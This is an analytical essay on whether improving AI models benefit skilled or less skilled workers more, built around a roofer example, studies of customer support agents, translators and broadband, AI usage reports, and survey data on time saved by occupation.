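| 99% | 27.9 | 19.7 |

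The roofer who can check the tool's answers benefits even from mediocre models, while the one who can't benefits only from good ones. Above about 94% accuracy, checking takes more time than it saves, so both do best by trusting the tool. An improvement from 80% to 95% therefore helps the less able roofer more, saving 19.5 minutes compared with 5.5 for the one who can check.

Acemoglu and his co-authors argue that a tool has to be nearly flawless if it replaces a worker's judgement, but not if it assists the worker. A laser level, for example, can be fallible and still be useful to a builder who would notice if it were badly out, though this is less true for a beginner.

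The calculation also assumes that the roofer knows how accurate her tool is. If she gives up on any app that misleads her once in its first ten uses, she has a 40% chance of abandoning one that is right 95% of the time and an 11% chance of keeping one that is right only 80% of the time. Word of mouth and published tests can help, but an average over all users' questions may not apply to old slate roofs in a wet climate.

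Models have recently become more accurate, at least on some kinds of question. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) reports an internal test on detailed financial, medical and legal questions. GPT-5.6 Luna, the new default for free users, gave about 62% fewer answers containing a factual error than the earlier GPT-5.5 Instant.

Whether a drop of that size brings in new users depends on the older model's error rate. If the older model were wrong about roofs 20% of the time, a 62% drop would bring the rate down to 7.6%, which would meet the roofer's threshold. If it were wrong half the time, the new model would be wrong 19% of the time, and she still wouldn't use it. OpenAI gives only the relative change, and nobody has published error rates for questions about roofs.

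### Expertise on call

The economist David Autor (2024) argues in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* that computers made information easy to get, which mainly benefited professionals who had the training to make decisions with it. Ordinary software could follow only written rules, but AI learns from examples, so it can also support judgement in cases that no rule covers. It could therefore let people without elite training take on some of the work of doctors, lawyers and other experts. Autor presents this as something societies could achieve if they use AI well, not as a forecast.

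Autor's model is the American nurse practitioner, a registered nurse with an extra master's degree who can diagnose patients and prescribe drugs, as only doctors once could. Their number nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022, to about 224,000. Electronic records helped them make better decisions, but Autor gives most of the credit to new training courses, certification and changes in the law, which nurses won despite opposition from the doctors' lobby. The same may apply to the building trades, where an app that can guide a roofer through rewiring an attic fan doesn't give her an electrician's licence.

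Autor expects AI to become useful to more people who already have some relevant training, such as an experienced medical worker who needs to use an unfamiliar type of catheter, but he doesn't expect it to turn untrained people into experts. A nail gun saves a roofer a lot of time but is dangerous for a hobbyist. He also imagines following a YouTube video to replace the fuse box in his nineteenth-century house, and discovering halfway through that his fuse box isn't quite like the one in the video. An electrician could have used the same video safely.

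How many more people the tool helps may depend on how capable the model is. Someone following a repair video can show a model his fuse box through a phone camera, and the model can point out that it differs from the one in the video and tell him to stop. Better models could supply some of what Autor calls foundational expertise, but not manual skill or the habit of noticing that something is wrong before touching it.

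Autor's evidence comes mostly from desk work. In three experiments he cites, AI helped people with writing, programming and customer support. In a fourth, radiologists received predictions from an AI system that was at least as accurate as nearly two-thirds of them, yet their diagnoses didn't improve. They often overruled the system's confident predictions and deferred to its uncertain ones. They had plenty of medical expertise but didn't know when to rely on the tool.

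There is less evidence from hands-on trades. Engineers who use the Electrician's Assistant reportedly write their maintenance reports in half the time, but writing reports is office work. Acemoglu and colleagues suspect that AI has even more potential in jobs that don't need a degree than in ordinary white-collar ones. They have no data on whether the assistant has raised anyone's pay.

Acemoglu and his co-authors also discuss ride-hailing apps, a much older tool that opened up a manual job to more people. With the apps, drivers no longer needed to know a city's streets or hold a taxi licence. The number of taxi drivers and chauffeurs in the United States rose by around 60% between 2000 and 2018. Their average earnings fell relative to other workers'. The researchers think the apps probably explain both changes.

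*Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) illustrates this trade-off with two clerical jobs that computers changed over about 40 years. Software took over the simpler tasks of accounting clerks, such as filing and basic arithmetic. The remaining work was harder, so fewer people qualified for it. Employment fell by 32% and wages rose by 39%. Inventory clerks lost their most expert tasks to scanners and tracking systems. More people could then do the job, and employment rose by 175% while wages fell by 13%. Autor and Thompson name the skilled trades among the fields that AI could open to more workers. If a better tool changed roofing the way computers changed inventory work, it would help more people become roofers but reduce what existing roofers could charge.

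Expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, so anything that spreads it can lower its price. For that reason, Acemoglu and his co-authors won't call tools that spread expertise unambiguously good for workers. The economist Joshua Gans replies in *WTF is pro-worker AI?* that the same objection would apply to schools. People who could read and write did very well when few others could, but nobody concludes that teaching everyone to read was bad for workers.

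Gans is right about the number of people who benefit. Someone who can now do a repair that used to be beyond her has gained, whatever happens to the going rate. A roofer already in the trade could gain or lose. An app that helps her design a ventilation system, which used to be an engineer's job, may also help her labourer trace leaks, which used to be her job.

### Recording what tradespeople know

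An app can share only what somebody has written down or recorded, and much of what tradespeople know has never been either. Noah Smith proposes on Noahpinion that factory workers wear recording glasses and gloves, which is partly a way to capture this knowledge and pass it on. He writes that Chinese rare-earth refiners have spent four decades accumulating small chemical tricks that American and Japanese firms can't copy quickly. If AI could find such tricks in recordings and sensor data, weaker firms would catch up with the best ones much faster. He adds that this might also give firms less reason to innovate.

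Smith's examples are large plants that repeat the same process. A refinery can change one step and measure the result soon afterwards, so it can run many experiments a year. A roofer works on a different building each week and may not find out for several winters whether her way of sealing a chimney works. One small crew could learn little from its own recordings. A roofing manufacturer might do better if it collected recordings from hundreds of crews and linked them to later leak claims. The Electrician's Assistant already does a modest version of this with written records, since experienced electricians documented most of the faults in its database.

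The best roofers may not want to take part, because they would be giving away the expertise that lets them charge more. Acemoglu and his co-authors propose intellectual property protection for workers' expertise, which might give these roofers a share of the proceeds. The same equipment could be used against them. Acemoglu and his co-authors guess that the cleaners' assistant differs little technically from the app Amazon uses to hire, monitor and dismiss its delivery drivers.

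Smith may be right that a factory with sensors on every machine could do this without a more intelligent model. But it seems harder to work out from a video which of a roofer's many small movements keeps the water out. A model that could do that would be more capable in a way that matters to the roofer, even if it were no better at mathematics.

### The capability overhang

More than a billion people use ChatGPT every week, but most use only a little of what it offers. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defines the overhang as the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them. It measures the gap by counting reasoning tokens, the units of text that a model generates while working through a problem before it answers.

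A subscriber at the 95th percentile of the $20-a-month ChatGPT Plus plan uses seven times as much reasoning as the median subscriber, and almost three times as much per message. OpenAI employees average 15 times as much as the typical subscriber. Even at companies that pay for ChatGPT, 14% of active users have never tried a reasoning model and 12% have never used search.

OpenAI attributes the overhang to gaps in access and in "agency", by which it means the ability and incentive to use AI for real work. Unequal access to models can't explain the sevenfold difference, because everyone in that comparison pays for the same plan. But users may also differ in what they need. A roofer uses far more nails than the median household, but that doesn't mean the household uses too few. Similarly, someone whose questions are mostly about prices and the weather will use few reasoning tokens and lose nothing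 by it.

OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026), published the same month, instead describes the overhang as the gap between what AI can do and the value people get from it. Reasoning tokens don't measure that value. OpenAI does cite a survey of 9,000 workers in which those who used more advanced features reported saving more time, but people whose work suits those features would both use them more and save more time.

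People in the leading countries use data analysis and coding agents two to four times as much as people in a typical country, while use of voice, image generation and search is spread much more evenly. This difference also has more than one possible explanation. Perhaps tools spread furthest when they require little of the user, or perhaps far more people need to look things up than to analyse data.

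Some of the gap came from the design of the product. Before GPT-5, users had to choose a reasoning model from a menu, but GPT-5 came with a router that could choose one for them. Three days after GPT-5's release in August 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24% (quoted in Willison, 2025).

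The menu was evidently much of what had kept free users from using reasoning models. Their use of these models rose at least sevenfold in a few days, too fast for millions of people to have learned new skills. The journalist Chris Stokel-Walker, in *You're using ChatGPT all wrong*, instead took the low figures to mean that most people use AI badly.

OpenAI later withdrew the router from free users and subscribers to its cheapest plan. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* suggests that most people didn't want to wait, sometimes for minutes, for a better answer. Since August 2026 free users have had a button that makes the model think for longer, but OpenAI hasn't said how many use it. Choosing the faster answer is sensible for everyday questions, though it may be a mistake for a question about something like a structural beam.

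As OpenAI's head of product, Fidji Simo wrote in *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026* that models can do far more than most people experience. Evans replies in *How will OpenAI compete?* (February 2026) that talk of a "capability gap" seems to be a way to avoid admitting that the product has no clear fit with what people want. Only 5% of ChatGPT's users pay, and 80% sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025. Evans takes this to mean that most people use it a couple of times a week at most, although 1,000 messages a year is about 19 a week.

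Evans writes that if someone can't think of anything to do with ChatGPT this week, it isn't obvious that a better model will change that. The person may not know what to type into an empty text box, or a chatbot may be the wrong product for the purpose, however good its model is. For the roofer, the right product might be an estimating program that measures the roof from a photograph, with no chat.

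In *Useful Outsourcing Is Hard* (2024), the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that people get little use from AI because of how they have arranged their work. He suggests asking whether you could hand a task to a human assistant who worked for free and knew only what you sent by email. If you couldn't, he argues, the limits of AI are not the problem. Gwern struggled to spend more than about $50 a month on AI. Yet he would have paid $100 each time he could type one sentence and get back a short essay in his own style, ready to edit or approve, which would have come to $1,000 a month for perhaps ten ideas. He thought the models of the time could probably have done this if someone had trained them on his notes and connected them to his files.

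The same test applies to the roofer. A free assistant, human or AI, could prepare her invoices only if she dictated measurements into her phone instead of writing them on scraps of shingle wrapper. Gwern concludes that low use is only weak evidence that a tool isn't capable. He also expects that people will use models to reorganise the work once the models are good enough, so in his view greater capability might eventually remove obstacles like her note-taking habits too.

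### Telling the explanations apart

An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could randomly assign several hundred roofers, cleaners and carers to five groups and compare them after six months. The first group would get only a better model. The second would keep the old model but get training and paid time to practise. The third would get a free human assistant who communicates only by phone message. The fourth group's employers would reorganise how workers record and share information. The fifth, a control group, would carry on as before.

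If capability is what holds people back, the first group should do best, and its improvement should come in jumps, on the tasks where the new model has passed the accuracy those workers need. If OpenAI is right about agency, training should help more, and its effect should last after the course ends. If the people with a human assistant hardly use the assistant either, they either have no use for such help or would have to reorganise their work first, and the fourth group's results would help to show which. The researchers would have to measure hours, earnings or the quality of care, because people could send more messages and use more reasoning tokens just by playing with the tool.

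Existing usage data can't replace such an experiment. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task. This fits the idea that people learn what the tool is for, but the count of tasks is cumulative, so it can only rise, and the models changed during those months. The figures don't separate roofers from programmers, and surveys that count AI users in the trades rarely record which model they used.

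The switch to GPT-5.6 Luna in August 2026 was closer to a test, because it gave a new model to a great many people who hadn't asked for one. But within about a week OpenAI also removed the limits on free text chats and added the button for longer thinking, so a rise in use could have come from any of the three changes.

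## The case that the gains go to users with skills of their own

The same AI app may help a roofer with twenty years' experience much more than a beginner, or the other way round. People who expect the experienced roofer to gain more compare AI to a professional camera, which is most useful to someone who already takes good pictures. Others compare it to satellite navigation, which is most useful to drivers who don't know the city. If the camera is the better comparison, a better model will mainly help people who already know what to ask and can tell a good answer from a bad one.

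### Two patterns

Let $V(c,s)$ be the usefulness of a tool with capability $c$ to a user with skill $s$, compared with having no tool. Take two tools, $c_2$ more capable than $c_1$, and two users, $s_2$ more skilled than $s_1$. Skill complementarity means that the more skilled user gains more from the improvement:

$$V(c_2,s_2)-V(c_1,s_2) \;>\; V(c_2,s_1)-V(c_1,s_1)$$

If $V$ is smooth, this is the same as $\partial^2 V/\partial c\,\partial s > 0$. Levelling is the opposite case, where the less skilled user gains more and the inequality is reversed.

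Suppose there are 20 difficult leaks that neither roofer can trace alone. The app can trace some of them, but only from a photograph of the right part of the roof, which may be several feet uphill from the stain on the ceiling. The experienced roofer photographs the right part 80% of the time and the beginner 30%. With the right photograph, the older app traces the leak half the time and the newer one three-quarters of the time.

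| Complementarity: difficult leaks traced, out of 20 | Older app | Newer app | Gain from the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 20 × 0.3 × 0.50 = 3 | 20 × 0.3 × 0.75 = 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Experienced roofer | 20 × 0.8 × 0.50 = 8 | 20 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 12 | 4 |

Now suppose there are 20 ordinary leaks, for which any photograph will do. The beginner can trace 8 of them unaided, and the experienced roofer can trace 16. The older app traces 10 and the newer one 15. Each roofer relies on the app only if it has a better record than they do.

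| Levelling: ordinary leaks traced, out of 20 | No app | Older app | Newer app | Gain from the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 8 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| Experienced roofer | 16 | 16 | 16 | 0 |

Both tables have the same two roofers and the same two apps. The tables differ in whether the user has to give the app something that only experience provides.

The definition is about the next improvement in the tool. The value of having the tool at all can follow the opposite pattern, as in the earlier example of repair advice.

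Whether experts gain more than beginners can also depend on the unit of measurement, as with the gap between roofers and programmers. If a tool makes everyone 20% faster, an expert gains more repairs a day than a beginner, but both improve by the same percentage.

### Computers and broadband

The best evidence for complementarity comes from older technologies. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, wanted to know why firms and industries that adopted computers also employed more graduates. They argue that a computer can take over tasks that follow explicit rules, such as keeping records or repetitive assembly, and makes people more productive at tasks that don't, such as diagnosing an illness or managing a team. They call the first kind of task routine. In their model, output is

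$$Q=(L_R+C)^{1-\beta}\,L_N^{\beta}$$

where $L_R$ is routine labour, $C$ is computing, $L_N$ is non-routine labour and $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. Computing simply adds to routine labour, so it can replace a clerk. One more unit of non-routine labour produces an extra $\beta\left((L_R+C)/L_N\right)^{1-\beta}$, which rises with $C$. As computers get cheaper and firms buy more of them, a manager's hour becomes more valuable.

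Autor and his co-authors matched official descriptions of American jobs with employment data from 1960 to 1998. From the 1970s on, analytical and interactive work grew while routine work shrank, and the shift was concentrated in the industries that computerised fastest. This shift could account for about 60% of the estimated growth in demand for graduates relative to other workers. Almost half of that effect came from changes inside occupations that kept the same name.

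This is a good precedent for the programmer but not for the roofer. Janitors and truck drivers do manual work that doesn't follow explicit rules. Autor and colleagues predicted "limited opportunities for substitution or complementarity" for such work and left it out of their model. Their index of this kind of work fell fastest in the 1960s (by 3 points) and slowest in the 1990s (by 0.6 points a decade), which suggests that computers had little to do with the decline.

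Broadband provides a cleaner test, because the Norwegian government extended it to different municipalities at different times. Akerman, Gaarder and Mogstad (2015), in *The Skill Complementarity of Broadband Internet*, compared how wages changed as broadband arrived, controlling for fixed differences between municipalities and for nationwide changes in each year. When broadband became available to another 10% of a municipality's households, graduates' wages rose by about 0.2%. By 2007, graduates earned 1.8% more than they would have without the expansion, and everyone else earned an estimated 0.6% less. The loss was statistically significant only for people who hadn't finished high school.

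Firms with a telephone line already had dial-up internet, so the study measures the value of improving a tool as well as of having one, although the improvement was in speed rather than intelligence. It also shows that users may receive only a small share of the gain. Akerman and colleagues estimate that about a fifth of the increase in graduates' productivity went into their pay, at least in the short run.

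Both studies compare people in different jobs. Akerman and his co-authors define a skilled worker as one with a degree, so a master roofer who left school at eighteen counts as unskilled. They also find that broadband helped graduates largely because graduates tend to have jobs with a lot of abstract problem-solving. In the earlier accounting, that is a difference in task shares. This finding supports the view that people who do little analysis at work gain little from such tools, but it doesn't show that a good roofer gains more than a bad one.

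### What people ask and what they get back

Usage data from AI chatbots also seem at first to show complementarity. Anthropic (2026) had its model, Claude, estimate how many years of education a reader would need to understand each prompt and answer in a million conversations from November 2025. The averages for prompts and answers correlated at 0.925 across 117 countries and 0.928 across 50 US states. Anthropic concluded in its January report that how people prompt the model determines how effective it can be.

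The same report estimates that Claude makes tasks nine times as fast when the prompt requires 12 years of schooling, and twelve times as fast when it requires 16. Claude's success rate is slightly lower on harder tasks, falling from 70% on tasks that need less than a high-school education to 66% on college-level ones, but the gains are still larger on the harder tasks after Anthropic allows for failures.

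The difference between a twelvefold speedup and a ninefold one is small for someone with a fixed amount of work to do. An hour's work takes five minutes instead of six minutes and forty seconds. That person saves 92% of the time on the harder task and 89% on the easier one. The difference matters more to people who can use the time they save to do more of the same work. Both speedups are based on Claude's own estimates of how long the tasks would take with and without it.

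Anthropic's June 2026 report found a correlation of 0.87 between the reading levels of prompts and answers in individual conversations. Answers averaged about one year of education above the prompts. The gap was widest when people described something for Claude to build, at 2.6 years for images and 1.9 for games, and close to zero for blog posts, emails and academic papers. Anthropic suggests that part of the gap may be due to register, since people type tersely and Claude replies in polished prose.

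The June report also counts the tokens in each conversation, including the user's messages and Claude's reasoning and answers. It matches each work conversation to the occupation in which people usually do that kind of task. Conversations matched to the best-paid third of occupations used 2.07 times as many tokens as those matched to the worst-paid third. They had 1.53 times as many rounds, and Claude wrote 1.34 times as much in each round. About 44% of the relationship between wages and tokens arises because users ask for things that take more computing, such as apps, in conversations matched to better-paid occupations.

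None of this shows that a user's skill causes the benefit. The subject of a conversation affects how difficult both the prompt and the answer are. A question about contract law uses difficult words and so does a correct answer, while a roofer who asks how far apart to put her nails needs only a number and perhaps a warning about wind. An answer that was harder to read wouldn't be more useful to her. Users may also paste in a draft for Claude to revise, which makes the prompt and the answer two versions of the same text. Claude also rated both, so if it overrated the difficulty of medical vocabulary, for example, both scores would rise.

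People also choose what to ask. Anthropic found that countries with more sophisticated prompts had lower success rates, and suggests this is because educated users attempt harder tasks. The occupation in the token data may also not be the user's own. A roofer who writes an advertisement for her firm may count as a marketing manager. More rounds of conversation could mean a fruitful collaboration or several failed attempts. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, yet conversations about pharmacists' tasks use about a twentieth as many tokens. A short answer about whether two drugs are safe together may be worth more than a long report.

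A simple experiment could test whether the correlation reflects writing style or trade knowledge. Researchers could collect roofers' questions, have an editor rewrite half of them in graduate-level prose without adding any facts, and ask other roofers to grade the answers without knowing which version of the question produced them. If the rewritten questions got answers that were harder to read but no more useful, the correlation would reflect style. In a second round, the editor could keep the plain language but add details an experienced roofer would mention, such as the pitch of the roof and the age of the shingles. If that improved the answers, it would be evidence that trade knowledge makes the tool more useful. Strict complementarity would also require the added details to matter more with a better model, and Anthropic's figures don't include that comparison.

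### Levelling in customer support

Studies of workers' output with and without AI have often found that it narrows the gap between weaker and stronger workers. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,172 customer support agents for a company that sells business software. A tool based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, read customers' messages and suggested replies, which agents could send, edit or ignore. Agents got access at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting.

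On average, agents with the tool resolved 15% more problems per hour. The least skilled fifth, judged by their earlier speed, success rate and customer ratings, resolved 36% more, or about one extra problem every two hours. The most skilled fifth resolved no more than before, and the quality of their work fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who worked without it.

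Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the tool reproduced the best agents' habits and so spread them to others. Weaker agents who used it began to write more like stronger ones, who had little to learn from it because they already worked that way. The gains were largest on moderately rare problems, which an agent might not have seen before but which were common enough for the system to have been trained on them. During outages, agents who had used the tool still worked faster than they had before they got it, so they had apparently learned something from it.

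Luck can distort any study that sorts workers by past performance. Some agents in the bottom fifth have just had a bad few months and would have improved anyway. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors looked for this effect and found no strong sign of it. A newer experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba controls for it better because agents were given the tool at random, so the unlucky ones in the control group would have recovered too.

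Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, report that weaker agents at Alibaba again gained most, in both speed and customer ratings. Ratings fell for the top fifth of agents, and more of their customers came back with the same problem within three days. Agents handle several chats at once, and the best ones spent longer away from each chat when they used the tool, so it may have disrupted a way of working that already suited them. Across all agents, the tool raised ratings but made no significant difference to how many customers had to come back.

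The narrower gap between weaker and stronger support agents is compatible with the older findings about graduates, because AI could help programmers much more than cleaners while also helping the weakest programmers more than the best. But support by text chat differs from most of the jobs in question, because the worker's whole output is text, which the tool can write.

### Which skill is missing

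*The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, a theoretical paper by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), separates skills in a way that helps to explain when each pattern should appear. They model people who repeatedly try to improve how they do a task. This takes implementation skill, which is the ability to carry out an improvement, and judgement, which includes noticing that there is something to improve. They assume that cognitive tools replace implementation skill. If so, the ability to spot an opportunity always becomes more valuable as the tools get better. Other kinds of judgement may or may not, depending on the tool.

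A support agent's customers type out their problems, and the tool reads them at the same time as the agent, so the agent doesn't need to spot the problem. A new agent lacks knowledge of the product and a good way to explain it, and the tool supplies both. Taxi drivers with a system that suggested where to find customers were in a similar position, and the least experienced benefited most. But a business owner has to decide which of many problems to ask about and which advice to follow. In a trial with Kenyan entrepreneurs, AI helped the stronger ones and harmed the weaker ones.

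In jobs such as caring and roofing, workers sometimes know what they need to ask, but sometimes need experience to notice that there is a question. If a doctor has prescribed a new inhaler, a new carer knows she needs to learn how to use it, and an app can show her. If a patient is a little quieter than usual, an experienced carer may notice and ask the app what could cause it, while someone who met him last week sees nothing to ask about.

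Judging the answer also takes skill, though advice can be easier to check in the physical trades than in some office work. A roofer who follows bad advice about the source of a leak can sometimes discover the error within minutes by running a hose over the spot. But other mistakes, such as poor attic ventilation that slowly rots the boards, take years to appear, and only an experienced roofer can catch the bad advice in time.

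### What a better model changes

To find out whether greater capability helps skilled or less skilled users more, researchers have to test models of different strength with users of different skill levels. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) tested this with 300 professional translators, who completed 1,800 tasks with one of 13 language models or with none. For every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model, translators worked 12.3% faster, got better grades and earned 16.1% more per minute. The gains were four times as large for less skilled translators. If that ratio holds for speed and the two groups were equal in size, a tenfold increase made the less skilled group about 20% faster and the more skilled group about 5% faster.

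That is levelling in the strict sense, because the gain comes from having a better model, not just from having one at all. The theory would also predict levelling in this case, because the client has already chosen the text, so the translator doesn't have to find the problem, and the model supplies much of what a weaker translator lacks.

Merali (2025) ran a later experiment, under the same title, with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Each year of progress in models cut the time their tasks took by 8%. Even among these office workers, the gains were much larger on analytical tasks than on agentic ones, in which the model has to use other software.

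In the customer support study, agents who got the tool later received a more recently updated version, but their first-month gains were about the same as those of agents who had started with an earlier one. This smaller piece of evidence supports neither pattern, and the updates may have been minor.

Who gains more depends largely on what a new model gets better at. In the first table, the newer app was better only at interpreting the right photograph, which favoured the experienced roofer and so produced complementarity. If it could also recognise half of the photographs that show the wrong place and tell the user where to point the camera instead, the beginner would supply the right photograph 65% of the time and the experienced roofer 90%. The beginner would then trace about 9.8 of the difficult leaks and the experienced roofer 13.5. Compared with the older app, the beginner would gain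 6.8 and the experienced roofer only 5.5, so the result would be levelling.

This kind of levelling applies only to the part of the work that the model can do. In the earlier example of ordinary leaks, the beginner could trace 8 out of 20 and the experienced roofer 16. If he can properly repair 40% of the leaks whose cause he knows and she can repair 95%, he completes 3.2 repairs without an app and she completes 15.2. With a perfect app, both would trace every leak, and they would complete 8 and 19. He gains more than she does, 4.8 repairs against 3.8, but the gap between them shrinks only from 12 to 11, because what he mostly lacks is manual skill.

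## Whether time savings have grown as models improved

Merali compared stronger and weaker models in experiments with translators and office workers. For roofers, cleaners and carers, the closest substitute is to check whether the time they report saving has risen as models have improved. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimated in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or about 21 points between the end of 2024 and the middle of 2026. The points have no natural unit, so we can't use them to work out how much extra time people should be saving. But if every gain in capability made the tools more useful in every kind of job, savings should have risen in all of them.

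### How the survey measures time saved

The Real-Time Population Survey, which supplied the adoption figures quoted earlier, also asks about time savings. About 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 complete it online each quarter. The survey company Qualtrics recruits them from its panel of about 15 million people and pays them 30 to 50 percent of the $5.50 it receives for each completed survey.

The panel isn't a random sample, so Qualtrics invites people in proportions that match the country by sex, age, education, income and other characteristics. The researchers then weight the answers to match the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly survey of employment. They also drop anyone who finishes in less than half the typical time or won't promise to give their best answers.

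Bick and colleagues report that the survey's results agree with government surveys on measures they didn't adjust for, such as earnings and job tenure. Its figure for ChatGPT use also matches one from a survey that recruited people by postal address and included some without internet access. These checks cover the whole population, not individual trades. Roofers who answer paid online surveys may be more comfortable using apps than most roofers, and weighting by age and education can't fully correct for that.

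*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) reports time saved as a share of all hours worked in each occupation group. People who used generative AI for their job in the previous week estimate how many extra hours they would have needed to do the same work without it, choosing from brackets that range from less than one hour to more than four. Everyone else counts as having saved no time.

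### Rising and flat savings

The last column of the table compares the average of the first three quarters with the average of the last three, because the quarterly figures fluctuate.

| Share of work hours saved (%) | Q4 2024 | Q1 2025 | Q2 2025 | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Change in average (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All workers | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 | +0.5 |
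| Computer and mathematical | 2.6 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 4.8 | +1.0 |
| Management | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 3.7 | +1.0 |
| Business and financial | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 2.9 | +1.3 |
| Office and administrative support | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.0 | +0.7 |
| Construction and extraction | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.3 | +0.1 |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
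| Production | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 1.6 | −0.1 |
| Food preparation and serving | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.2 | −0.1 |
| Transport and material moving | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | +0.2 |
| Cleaning and grounds maintenance | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.0 | +0.4 |
| Healthcare support | 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.0 | +0.3 |
| Personal care and service | – | – | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.9 | – |
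| Farming, fishing and forestry | 1.5 | 0.6 | 2.9 | 0.8 | 3.5 | 0.9 | 1.3 | +0.3 |

The average time saved in a forty-hour week rose from 63 minutes to 115 in computer and mathematical jobs. Across all workers, including those who don't use AI, it rose from 34 minutes to 52. In construction it started and ended at about half an hour and stayed between 27 and 34 minutes.

Comparing the first and last quarters is misleading in some of the other rows. Repair workers' savings seem to have fallen, but only because their first quarter was their highest. Cleaners' savings seem to have doubled, but they had reported 0.6% three months before they reported 2.0%. In food service, the last quarter is well above the first, yet the average fell slightly. Judged by the averages, savings barely changed in construction, repair, production and food service, but rose by 0.7 to 1.3 points in the four groups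 of office jobs.

Office support workers at first saved about half as much time as construction workers, but ended up saving about one and a half times as much. Few people in either group are highly paid analysts, so the difference can't simply be between elite jobs and the rest. The difference fits the view that a tool helps most where much of the work is already text.

Care workers could be an exception, but their gains in time savings are smaller than the swings from quarter to quarter. Savings in healthcare support averaged 0.9% of hours in the early quarters and 1.2% in the late ones, and savings in personal care also ended higher than they began.

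### More users or better tools

Most of the rise in time savings across the whole workforce seems to have come from people using generative AI more, not from saving more time with each use. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* (2026) reports that the share of workers who had used generative AI for their job in the previous week rose from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2% in the second quarter of 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share of work hours in which people used it grew from 4.1% to 6.3%.

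Dividing the hours people saved by the hours they used AI gives a rough estimate of the time saved per hour of use. This was about 21 minutes in mid-2026, compared with 21 to 24 minutes at the start, depending on whether we use the savings from the last quarter of 2024 or the first quarter of 2025. Bick and colleagues also found that people who use AI at work spent about as many hours a week using it as before.

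Better models may still have been faster to work with. If people started with the tasks where AI helped most and later added tasks where it helped less, the average time saving could stay the same even as every old task got quicker. They may also have started to attempt harder tasks.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) reports that the share of construction workers who use AI for their job also rose, from 27% in late 2024 to 34% in mid-2026. Using the same three-quarter averages as before, the share rose from 30% to 34%, while the time saved per user fell from about 96 minutes a week to 92. In production jobs, the share rose from 30% to 35%, and the time saved per user fell from over two and a quarter hours a week to a little under two. The pattern could mean that new users have less to gain from AI, or it could be noise.

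These savings are well below the four hours of weekly office work the roofer had in the earlier example. If a typical construction worker who uses AI also has four hours and saves an hour and a half, two and a half hours remain, so a lack of paperwork doesn't explain why savings stopped growing. The models may already have been good enough at the parts people gave them, or the remaining work may have depended on measurements and decisions that never reached the app.

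### What the survey could miss

Some of these groups are small. The four waves from August 2025 to May 2026 include 13,920 workers with usable occupation data, or about 3,500 a wave. A group that makes up 5% of the workforce would have about 175 respondents in each. If ten more of them reported saving four hours of a forty-hour week, the group's average would rise by more than half a percentage point. In farming, savings fell from 3.5% to 0.9% in three months, which no change in the tools can plausibly explain.

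The construction figures are much steadier. If savings in construction had grown at the same rate as for all workers, they would have reached about 2.0%, well above any figure in the series. Repair and production figures typically differ from their own average by about 0.3 points. A doubling would probably have been visible, but a gain of a few tenths of a point, worth perhaps ten minutes a week, could be hard to distinguish from normal variation.

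People are also bad at judging how much time they save, as METR's experiment with developers found. A constant exaggeration matters less here because the test compares one date with another. If everyone reports twice their true saving, a flat trend still looks flat. The problem would be more serious if the exaggeration changed over time, for instance because programmers had read more about AI making them faster. The brackets also have no option for people the tool slowed down.

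The figures don't show growth within the top and bottom brackets. A programmer whose saving grows from five hours to fifteen stays in the top bracket, so the figures probably understate the growth in computer jobs. They might also miss much of what a better model could do for people with little office work, whose gains may fall within the first hour. For example, a cleaner whose saving grows from ten minutes to fifty stays in the bottom bracket.

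Some workers use generative AI without knowing it, so Bick and colleagues treat their adoption figures as a lower bound. The survey gives ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples. A roofer whose estimating software uses a language model to word her quotations might answer that she doesn't use AI, and would then be counted as having saved no time. If software companies built more AI into trade software during these eighteen months, time savings in construction might have grown without appearing in the survey.

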